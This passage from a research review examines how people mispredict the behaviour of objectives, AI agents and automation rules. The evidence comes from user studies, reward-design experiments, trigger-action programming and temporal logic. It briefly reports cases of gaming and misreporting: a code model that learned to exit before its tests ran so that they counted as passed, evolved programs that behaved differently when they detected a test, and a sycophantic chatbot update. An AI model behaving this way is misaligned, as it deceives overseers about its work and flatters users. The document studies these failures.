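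Nobody got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, whichever explanations they saw. On four easy decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations was right. But when the agent did something counter-intuitive, every group scored at or below the 25% that guessing would give. For example, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening an ally, but it chose a more valuable target elsewhere. On three other decisions, participants with no explanations did best and those with both explanations did worst, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

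Describing an agent well is therefore poor evidence that someone can predict what it will do. An average prediction score can also mislead, because objectives go wrong in the cases where the best policy is not the one people first think of. Someone who predicts every ordinary move of the vacuum cleaner but misses the dumping would still score very well on most tests.

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) took a more open-ended approach to studying how people interpret a learning agent's behavior. Nine people watched a character learn to cross a frozen lake and described what they thought was happening. One inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although it was not rewarded for safety. In a second study, 34 people watched robots learn after reading a description of each robot's reward. One robot arm earned points for getting a box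 of medicine close to its target and for delivering it, but observers thought it also had other aims, such as placing the box safely for the patient.

The wording invited such answers. The first study, for example, asked, "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" Some observers in the second study also said the robot had no goal. The studies show that people readily form these beliefs, but they don't show how common the beliefs are. Still, a user who thinks a robot already cares about safety has no reason to mention safety in the objective, and may also give the robot misguided feedback.

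### Guessing what an AI would choose on someone's behalf

Delegating a decision to a chatbot raises a similar problem. A user may say only "choose for me", and whether that is a good instruction depends on what the chatbot will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured how well people predict those choices. In January 2025 they asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices with small amounts of real money at stake, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. The participants then read the exact instructions the researchers had given a chatbot acting for a busy user. They guessed the chatbot's average choice in each of the nine problems and in one new problem, and earned ten cents for each guess within 10% of the truth. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time but long since surpassed.

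| Problem | Average human choice | Average guess about the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens bet out of 200, on a favourable gamble | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, on a barely favourable gamble | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In all nine problems the average guess was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this *anthropomorphic projection*. They also found *self-projection*, in which people who gave away more themselves expected the AI to give away more, and people who took bigger risks expected it to take bigger risks.

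Their model captures each tendency with one number. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average human choice in a problem, $a$ the user's own choice and $y$ the AI's choice. The user's guess is then, apart from random error,

$$\bar{h} + \rho\,(a - \bar{h}) + r\,(y - \bar{h})$$

Both parameters lie between 0 and 1. People on average see the whole difference between the AI and humans if $r$ is 1, and none of it if $r$ is 0. The parameter $\rho$ is the share of a user's own peculiarity that the user attributes to the AI. A user with correct beliefs has $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0$.

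For the first problem in the table, the estimates are 0.20 for $r$ and 0.35 for $\rho$. Someone who would give away 50 tokens therefore expects the AI to give about 40, and someone who would give nothing expects about 22. GPT-4o gives 49 in both cases, because its instructions contain no information about the user's generosity.

Across the nine problems, He and colleagues estimate $r$ at between 0.08 and 0.20 and $\rho$ at between 0.15 and 0.49. The estimate of $r$ for the barely favourable gamble is misleading. GPT-4o bet less than people did, but participants guessed that it would bet more. The formula for $r$ gives 0.15 because it uses only the size of each gap, not its direction. Solving the equation above for the average guess would give about −0.22.

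Participants' own giving also predicted their guesses in the new problem, where they had no earlier answer to repeat, so they were not simply repeating themselves. A person who knows little about chatbots may reasonably treat their own choice as a clue to what a system trained on human writing would do. In September 2025, the researchers asked 300 new people to guess what other people had chosen. They found self-projection of about the same size, but these guesses were on average far more accurate than the guesses about chatbots.

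Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used it at least two days a week guessed about as inaccurately as everyone else, and they did not project significantly less. The estimates are consistent with a modest benefit from experience, but not with one large enough to eliminate the problem. Because this compares different people at one point in time, it doesn't show what effect practice with feedback would have.

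He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think self-projection will last longer, because people with different tastes will keep making different guesses about the same answer. Work on newer models gives little reason to think that prediction has become easy. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026) reports that the effect of context on models' choices varies greatly across models and cues. It warns that agreement between human and AI choices does not show that the same process produced them, so a user who sees an AI choose sensibly in one setting may still be surprised in the next.

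A user who correctly predicts an agent's choice may still disapprove of it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judged decisions about sharing money to be less socially appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a human did. A study of predictions would not measure these judgements of what an AI ought to do.

### How a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off

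He and colleagues use their model to show that improving an AI can harm a user who underestimates its faults. Suppose the user faces a decision whose details they don't know, and their loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the ideal one. They have three options. They can take a default action, with an expected loss of 1. They can spend some effort investigating, and then choose perfectly. Or they can delegate to an AI that misses the ideal action by the same distance every time.

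If $r$ is 0.5, the user thinks the AI misses by half as much as it really does, so they expect a quarter of the real loss.

| How far the AI misses | Real loss from delegating | Loss the user expects | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.41 | 1.10 | Never delegates |
| 1.9 | 3.61 | 0.90 | Delegates if investigating costs more than 0.90 |

The second AI is better on every decision, but it is just good enough that the user delegates to it. Each time they delegate, they lose 3.61, when they could have lost at most 1. A user with correct beliefs would not delegate to either AI, so the improvement would not harm them. Further progress eventually helps, but delegating is better than the default action only once the AI misses by less than 1.

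Self-projection can also leave a more eccentric user better off than a less eccentric one. Suppose an AI chooses perfectly for the average person, and users attribute 40% of their own peculiarity to it. A user whose ideal action is 1.6 away from the average expects to lose 0.92 by delegating, and will delegate if the effort of investigating outweighs that loss. The real loss is 2.56. A user who is 1.7 away expects to lose 1.04, recognizes that the AI doesn't suit them, and never delegates.

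This is theoretical, since nobody in the experiment delegated anything. But the measured values of $r$ are well below 0.5, and in this model people would be tempted to trust even worse systems when $r$ is that low.

### Judging an AI by a few of its answers

Most people learn what an AI can do by trying it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

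For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change people's predictions about the other. People did generalise between subjects that seem related, such as chemistry and metabolism, and they changed their predictions more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Generalising this way works badly for an AI with uneven abilities. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed a basic arithmetic question.

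Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's beliefs about each model matched its actual performance. GPT-4 ranked first when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally, and last when overconfidence counted 99 times as much. The evidence for the second ranking is weak, though it has attracted attention. The scores at that setting range only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are estimates from a small language model trained on the survey. The low scores of all eight models are more striking than their order. At that setting a score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and scores near 0.38 mean that people would have been about 60% confident in those wrong answers.

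One explanation, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer in *Human Learning about AI*, is that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. It got 82% right, and did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on harder problems, though the decline they expected was about half as steep as the one others expected for a human. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

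A field experiment found the effect outside mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expecting parents some mistakes by a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were baffling, such as recommending baby food. After seeing the understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the baffling ones.

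Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether feedback corrects these beliefs. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds of feedback, only 55% of participants had settled on that policy when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, and 34% gave every problem to the AI. Presenting the AI as a "black box" raised the share using the best policy to 73%.

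## What experts fail to foresee when an objective is optimised

Most of the people in those studies had no training in AI. Engineers who design rewards know how the learning algorithms work, and they can run an agent to see what it does before they settle on an objective. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. It found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error: they trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the reward and trained again. This takes less foresight than specifying the right reward in advance, but it can only reveal problems that occur during the trials.

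### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. It has 200 steps, and the aim is to be fed for as many of them as possible. Eating keeps it fed for only one step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

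Giving the agent one point for every step on which it is fed expresses this task exactly. Designers often add points for useful actions along the way, such as drinking, so that the agent learns faster. This is called *reward shaping*. Here a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

The researchers tried 5,196 such functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and counted the fed steps over 2,000 training episodes. They then trained new agents after changing either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

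Some rewards did well in one setup and badly in another. One gave 0.1 points for being fed and not thirsty and −1 in every other state. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents were fed for an average of somewhere between 43 and 51 steps per episode, but with 0.99 the average was between 2 and 10. Rankings of all the rewards by performance were almost unrelated across setups, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Comparing four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

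Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its own data too closely to work on new data. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since chance differences between training runs also change the rankings. In the most extreme comparison of algorithms, one reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated that comparison 30 times, the DDQN average fell to about 139,000 and the A2C average rose to about 15,000. The gap was still large, but it was likely to shrink because they had picked the reward with the largest gap.

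An overfitted reward may still be correctly specified. It may make the right policy optimal even though a particular agent fails to find that policy in time. These scores include every episode during learning, even those in which the agent performs badly. The discount factor is an exception, because changing it can change which policy is optimal. A designer who adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well can't easily tell whether the changes describe the task better or only help that agent learn. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the agent learn it.

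### Thirty people and a small grid

Thirty people then designed a reward for the same task. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout. Participants had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and they talked aloud as they worked. They had to train at least three agents before submitting their best configuration. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

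The experts were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. "Expert" is a generous term for them, since having passed a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify.

To judge a reward, the researchers computed an approximately optimal policy for it, using the participant's discount factor. They checked whether this policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the plain reward of one point for each step the agent was fed. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, but a poor choice of discount factor could still make a good reward fail.

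| | 6×6 grid (12 people) | 4×4 grid (18 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward works with food and water in adjacent corners | 10 | 15 | 25 (83%) |
| Reward works with food and water in opposite corners | 4 | 10 | 14 (47%) |

The other 16 people (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least the hardest layout. There were 12 possible layouts, and each person tried only about four different rewards on average, so some of them may never have watched their final reward in the layout where it fails.

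The participants also caused themselves unnecessary trouble. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of them shaped theirs.

The paper also reports that 68% of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards, but this figure is less reliable. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. A person counted as overfitting if any earlier reward beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, with any of three standard algorithms. That is only four steps per 200-step episode, and the test ignored which algorithm the person had chosen. Some cases were much clearer, such as the participant who abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

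### Judging each state by itself

The main cause of the wrong rewards was a simple mistake in reasoning. In the transcripts, 83% of participants set the numbers by ranking how good it was to be in each state. One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and should get 1 point, that being hungry and thirsty was worst and should get −1, and that not being thirsty was better than being fed. P25 ended up with these numbers:

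| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

This is a sensible enough ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises the sum over time, and the policy with the highest total is to stand at the water and drink forever.

A calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the 4×4 grid. The agent has just drunk and is lucky enough not to become thirsty on its way to the food. With a 10% chance of thirst on each step, it can then expect to eat for nine steps before a tenth on which it becomes thirsty. Ignoring discounting, the trip earns:

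| Part of the trip | Steps | Points per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, not thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eat and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

If the agent stays at the water for those 29 steps, it earns $29 \times 0.3 = 8.7$ points. The trip is actually even less worthwhile, because the agent has only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty.

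For food at distance $d$, a lucky trip earns $8.95 - 0.7d$ points and takes $2d + 11$ steps, while staying at the water for the same number of steps earns $0.6d + 3.3$. The trip earns more only if the food is at most four steps away, so the same reward can pass in one layout and fail in another.

Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not fix the problem. The lucky trip would then total −0.35 because of the thirsty walk home, and staying put would total 0. With the plain reward, the same trip earns 10 points and staying put earns 0.

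A similar mistake can spoil any task that has an end. If the discount factor is 0.99, a reward of 0.1 points per step forever has a discounted total of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points. An agent that can keep collecting this reward will therefore avoid finishing the task if finishing earns only 8 points.

This is a reasoning error, because the participants knew the rules of the world but didn't work out which policy would earn the most reward under their numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, and even those who understood this didn't always write a good reward function. P23 explained that giving a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. P23's own reward function gave that state 0.5 points, and it failed in the opposite-corners layout for this reason.

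### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published research on self-driving cars contains the same kind of mistake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They could estimate the total reward that nine of the papers would give to a car that stays parked and to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total.

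For example, suppose a reward pays 100 points for a 10 km drive, spread evenly over the distance, and takes away 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway has earned $50 - 20 = 30$ points, while a parked car has earned nothing. If the crash costs 150 points instead, the car that crashes ends up with −100, so parking is better. But one completed drive still makes up for that crash, so this reward favours driving over parking for any car that manages more than 15 km per crash. To favour driving only for cars that complete more than 10,000 drives per crash, the designer would have to set the penalty at about a million points. That looks absurd beside the 100 points for a drive, which may be why people who judge each number by its apparent size don't choose it.

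Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the real rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

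These designers may not have mispredicted anything. A severe penalty can teach a car that still drives badly to stop moving, so they may have deliberately chosen a lenient one to get training started. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should have a realistic penalty from the start, with a separate, temporary adjustment that softens it early in training. Still, a designer who picks a penalty because it helps the car learn has not shown that they know which behaviour would score best under it once the car drives well.

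The researchers also asked how the rewards had been designed. They got answers for eight of the 19 papers, and in all eight cases the method was trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. Booth and colleagues later overstate this result by citing it as a finding about all 19.

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the learned driving, and they suspect that designers had already removed them through trial and error. If a car drives in circles to collect points for progress, its designer will notice and change the reward. Less dramatic faults are more likely to survive. In the racing game, for example, the car was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, and the reward's designers acknowledged that this kept it from taking the best line.

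### Collections of surprises

People who find a striking loophole often tell others about it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) collects such cases. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Presumably the designers knew that blocks can be turned over but didn't think of it, which would make this another reasoning error.

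*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) gathers first-hand stories from researchers who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures. One concerns Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutated program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Speeds levelled off and then began rising again. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that appeared only in the test. Ofria had not known that they could distinguish the test environment from their usual one, so this was a belief error.

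Developers of language models have reported similar surprises. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that was rewarded for writing code that passed automated tests. The model learned to make the program exit before all the tests had run, and because of a bug, the training environment counted this as success.

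In the same year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, partly blames an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Staff had already discussed the risk of flattery but did not foresee that this reward would contribute to it. Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had set up a test for flattery before release.

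Such collections show that experts can be wrong about what an objective will lead to, and they are a useful source of ideas about what to check. But they can't show how often experts are wrong, because people submit the outcomes that surprised them and not the ones they expected. The collections also miss the loopholes that designers fix during trial and error, as well as those that nobody notices. The true rate of failure could therefore be higher or lower than the number of stories suggests.

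The stories also rarely include a prediction written down in advance. A designer who calls a result astonishing may never have formed a definite expectation, and after the fact almost any loophole looks obvious. Booth and colleagues' study is much better evidence because it counts the successes too. However, it covers only one task and, as in Rani and colleagues' experiment, nobody had to predict what their own objective would lead to.

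### The flour beetles

In the 1960s, some biologists, notably Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. They explained this by *group selection*, in which groups that bred without restraint would starve and die out, and restrained groups would replace them. Critics objected that within any group, the animals that bred most would leave the most descendants. Michael Wade later bred flour beetles in the laboratory, selecting for groups with few members. As the story is often told, the beetles ate one another's young instead of restraining their breeding, and anyone not misled by a pleasant picture of nature should have foreseen this.

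*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that Wade selected some groups of beetles for large group size and others for small. After nine rounds, the large groups averaged 178 beetles and the small ones 20. Cannibalism was more common in the groups selected for small size than in those selected for large size. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, which cites Wade's 1979 work, attributes the change in population size to larvae eating eggs, although popular versions often say the adults did the eating.

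The moral is less secure, because more cannibalism doesn't rule out less breeding, and a population can shrink in both ways at once. The earlier biologists were also thinking of groups that survive because they don't run out of food, whereas Wade selected groups with few beetles, and eating eggs directly reduces the number of beetles. The story would be evidence of a failed prediction only if someone had asked those biologists beforehand what Wade's procedure would produce.

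Supporters of group selection draw the opposite lesson from such experiments. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson cites laboratory work by Wade and others as proof that selecting among groups is effective, in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*. The beetles' numbers did change in the direction Wade selected for.

Wilson's favourite example better illustrates a badly chosen objective. William Muir wanted hens that laid more eggs. Breeding from the best layer in each cage rewarded hens for outlaying their cage-mates, and egg production fell because the winners were aggressive hens that laid more by suppressing their neighbours. Breeding from all the hens in the best cages raised production by 160% in six generations.

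Selection can also produce restraint, as Goldsby and colleagues found in an experiment in Avida, the system from Ofria's story. They divided the programs into 400 groups and regularly copied the groups that performed the widest variety of tasks. Within a group, a program ran faster if it did tasks with higher rewards, so it could crowd out the others. In groups that contained several lineages, the programs doing the most highly rewarded tasks evolved to limit their own reproduction, which left room for the rest.

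## What studies of end-user programming show

A reward is hard to choose partly because the agent searches for the best way to satisfy it. A homeowner who automates the lights doesn't have this problem, because the machine just executes the rules they write. This is a form of *end-user programming*, which Andrao (2025), in *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming*, describes as a set of techniques that let people create their own programs, usually without writing code. The languages are also tiny, so when a rule doesn't do what its author wanted, there is a good chance that the author misunderstood how the machine would run it.

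### A mind that fills the gaps

Pea (1986), in *Language-Independent Conceptual "Bugs" in Novice Programming*, sorted beginners' misunderstandings into three classes that occur in any programming language. *Parallelism* is the belief that different lines of a program are active at the same time. For example, a beginner writes "if the size is 10, print hello" at the top of a program and expects it to take effect whenever the size reaches 10, but the computer checks it once and moves on. *Intentionality* is the belief that the program has a purpose and looks ahead to achieve it, and *egocentrism* is the belief that it knows what its author meant. Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language interprets what people write.

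That assumption works well with people. A neighbour who agrees to water the plants will stop when the soil is wet, even if nobody told them to.

Designers of home automation later built languages in which the beginner's reading of "if" is correct. According to Andrao, Pane and colleagues found in 2001 that adults and children who can't program tend to phrase solutions as rules starting with "if" or "when". In a 2006 study by Dey and colleagues, 20 non-programmers described 371 home automations, 95% of them as rules. *Trigger-action programming* uses this form. Each rule pairs a trigger with an action ("if this, then that") and stays active until its owner removes it. IFTTT, a popular service named after the phrase, runs the action every time it detects a new trigger event.

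Trigger-action rules can express much of what people want from home automation. In 2014, Ur and colleagues collected 1,590 wishes from 318 people, and about 63% translated easily into such rules, though 22% of those needed more than one trigger or action. But people can misunderstand even the familiar words in these rules. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found non-programmers often read "then" as "afterward", while the machine treats it as "under these conditions".

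### The heater that stays on

Suppose someone with a greenhouse writes the rule "If the outside temperature drops below 5 °C, then turn on the heater." They expect the heater to run during cold spells. The machine compares each temperature reading with the previous one and sends the "on" command when the temperature falls from 5 °C or above to below 5 °C.

| Time | Outside | What the user expects | Command the machine sends | What the heater does |
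|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 7 °C | Off | None | Off |
| 21:00 | 4 °C | On | On | On |
| 06:00 | 1 °C | On | None | On |
| 09:00 | 8 °C | Off | None | On |
| 15:00 | 12 °C | Off | None | On |
| 21:00 | 4 °C | On | On (no effect) | On |

The heater does what the user expects until the next morning, so someone who tests the rule on the first evening will conclude that it works. At 09:00 the cold spell is over and the user expects the heater to go off. It stays on, because the end of a cold spell doesn't trigger a command and the heater runs until it receives one. This is a belief error about what the action causes, since the user thinks "turn on" means "heat until it gets warmer".

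Adding a second rule, "if the temperature rises above 5 °C, then turn off the heater", makes the heater turn off in the morning. But if a user creates both rules at 22:00, when it is already 4 °C outside, the temperature doesn't cross 5 °C during the night and neither rule triggers. The heater stays off and the plants freeze.

A different machine might send "on" at every check while the temperature is below 5 °C. That would save the plants, but anyone who switched the heater off by hand at midnight would find it on again a minute later. With only the original rule, this machine would also leave the heater running in the morning. The same rule produces different behaviour on the two machines, and neither does what the rule's author intended.

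### Moments and stretches of time

In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) distinguished the ideas that the greenhouse owner confused. A trigger can be an *event*, which happens at a moment, or a *state*, which lasts. An action can be instantaneous, like sending a message; extended, like brewing a pot of coffee, which takes time and then finishes by itself; or sustained, like switching on a light, which lasts until something reverses it. In two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules for a given behaviour.

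A rule can be ambiguous even if it combines only two states. Andrao discusses a rule that switches on the kitchen light if the room is occupied and night has fallen. The light might come on when someone walks into the kitchen after dark, or when night falls while someone is already cooking. A user who imagines only one of these cases won't notice the ambiguity.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) reports an online experiment in which 153 people predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which involved control flow, timing or inaccurate expectations. For most classes, participants found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour correctly when the bug was present. One example is a rule that orders a pizza if the user is less than a mile from a pizza shop. A machine that keeps rechecking this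 condition will keep ordering pizzas while the user stays nearby. Another bug is a loop in which two rules keep triggering each other.

People did worst where a correct prediction would have been most useful, as they did with the game-playing agent that Anderson and colleagues studied. But participants read rules someone else had written, so the experiment can't show how often people write such bugs themselves.

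### Several rules at once

Rules that are harmless alone can conflict. In a study published in 2017, Lana Yarosh and Pamela Zave gave people three rules that settled conflicts between four features of an automatic door lock, and asked them to predict whether the door would be locked in various situations. In one, you have driven home with shopping and are still carrying bags into the house five minutes later. The title of Yarosh's summary gives the result for that question: *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* A lawyer came closest to a perfect score, but nobody answered every question correctly.

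The headline figure comes from a single question and is probably not typical. The study is useful here because participants knew the rules, so they didn't need to guess what the lock could do. Their error was in reasoning about what followed from the rules. The mistakes also leaned in one direction. Yarosh thinks people intuitively expect an automatic lock to err on the side of staying locked, even when an unlocked door would be more convenient. They may have answered by thinking about what a good lock would do, which would fit Pea's superbug.

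How well people write rules depends heavily on the task. In a survey of 447 users about tools for finding faulty rules, more than 90% wrote an appropriate policy for some scenarios, and nobody did for others. Participants also didn't always object to the patterns that such tools flag as errors. A single error rate for all users would therefore mean little, and a researcher who labels a rule as buggy still has to check whether it conflicts with what its author wanted.

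### Saying what must hold over time

People who program robots often state requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), and software then looks for a plan that satisfies them. LTL describes a sequence of moments with a few operators. `always x` means x is true now and at every later moment, `eventually x` means x is true now or at some later moment, and `next x` means x is true at the following moment. `x until y` means y is eventually true and x is true at every moment before then.

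The research in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), and nobody noticed, though many in the audience knew some LTL. In a first round in 2020, 90 students wrote questions for one another and answered them, which showed where people disagreed. Three later rounds used the most productive questions, mostly about a panel with red, green and blue lights. Participants judged whether a sequence of lights satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences.

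| Wrong answers | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students thinking aloud (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a sequence | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

(The figures for judging a sequence count only answers that Greenman and colleagues traced to a particular misconception.)

The researchers who took part worked in fields such as formal methods, AI and robotics, and all of them had seen linear temporal logic (LTL) before, but they still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong. Rani and colleagues likewise found that people recognised an objective's consequences more easily than they wrote an objective, though all the participants in that study were new to the notation.

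The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, `red implies next not red` applies only to the first moment, so a light that is off at first can later turn red and stay red forever without violating the formula. For a robot, the same mistake could turn "never enter the nursery" into `not in nursery`. A robot that starts in the hall satisfies that formula before it moves, so it can then drive through the nursery.

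Another mistake concerns "eventually". To say that the red light is on at exactly one moment, several people wrote:

`eventually (red and next always not red)`

Suppose the light goes on, off, on again, and then off for good. The second flash is a moment of red followed by permanent darkness, so the formula is true, even though the light came on twice. The writers apparently took "eventually" to pick out the first red moment. A correct version says so explicitly:

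`(not red) until (red and next always not red)`

Greenman and colleagues found this "eager" reading among both students and researchers, and in a published robotics paper.

Some students also assumed that a light would not change unless the formula mentioned it, but in LTL anything the formula doesn't rule out can happen. In the first round, four replies claimed that a sentence could not be expressed in LTL, and all four were wrong. A user who blames the language for a bad objective may also be wrong, so the claim is worth checking.

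A wrong answer can be a slip rather than a misconception, so Greenman and colleagues asked the last group to explain their reasoning aloud. Much the same misconceptions appeared. Correct answers can also hide misconceptions. Someone who adds "and eventually y" to `x until y` has written an accurate formula, but probably doesn't know that "until" already guarantees y.

All the students came from one course at one university, and nobody was supposed to use software that could show what a formula permits. Such software might catch some of these errors in practice. On the other hand, the formulas were short, and real robot specifications can be much longer.

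### Which changes reduced errors

Greenman and colleagues traced some of the mistakes to the word "after", which meant "next" in Electrum, the LTL-based language that the 2021 students had learned. In English, "after" connects two clauses, so students wrote things like `red after (not red)`. Electrum treated the space before "after" as "and", and accepted the formula with a meaning the student hadn't intended. The researchers renamed the operator `next_state` for the next group and found some evidence that this helped. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed that a space should no longer count as "and" within a line. With that change, a formula like this one will produce an error message instead of being silently misread.

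Zancanaro and colleagues tested the wording of home automation rules. Thirty psychology students with no programming experience predicted the outcome of rules in six scenarios. The rules used "if" for every trigger in half the scenarios, and "when" for events and "while" for states in the other half. Students answered 64% of the questions correctly with "if" and 79% with "when" and "while", a statistically significant difference.

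Half the students also read an explanation that the machine checks its rules over and over. This matters most for rules that loop or trigger repeatedly, and each student saw one such faulty scenario in each wording:

| Correct predictions for faulty rules | "If" | "When" and "while" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation (15 students) | 2 | 7 |
| With the explanation (15 students) | 7 | 10 |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have given about 4 correct predictions out of 15. Students who saw "if" rules without the explanation did worse than that. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the explanation significantly improved predictions for the "if" rules (7 correct against 2). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so this is only weak evidence that explaining the cycle helps. The explanation had no significant effect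 over all six scenarios.

Students rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in every condition, so an interface that offers help only when users say they are unsure will miss many who need it.

Later work makes the benefit of "when" less certain. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) tested more than 80 non-programmers and suggests that "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people recognise an event. People use the two words interchangeably in ordinary speech. Ghiani and colleagues interviewed 18 people in 2017, and some complained that an interface built around "if", "when", "is" and "becomes" felt unnatural. The keywords did little to help them tell events from states.

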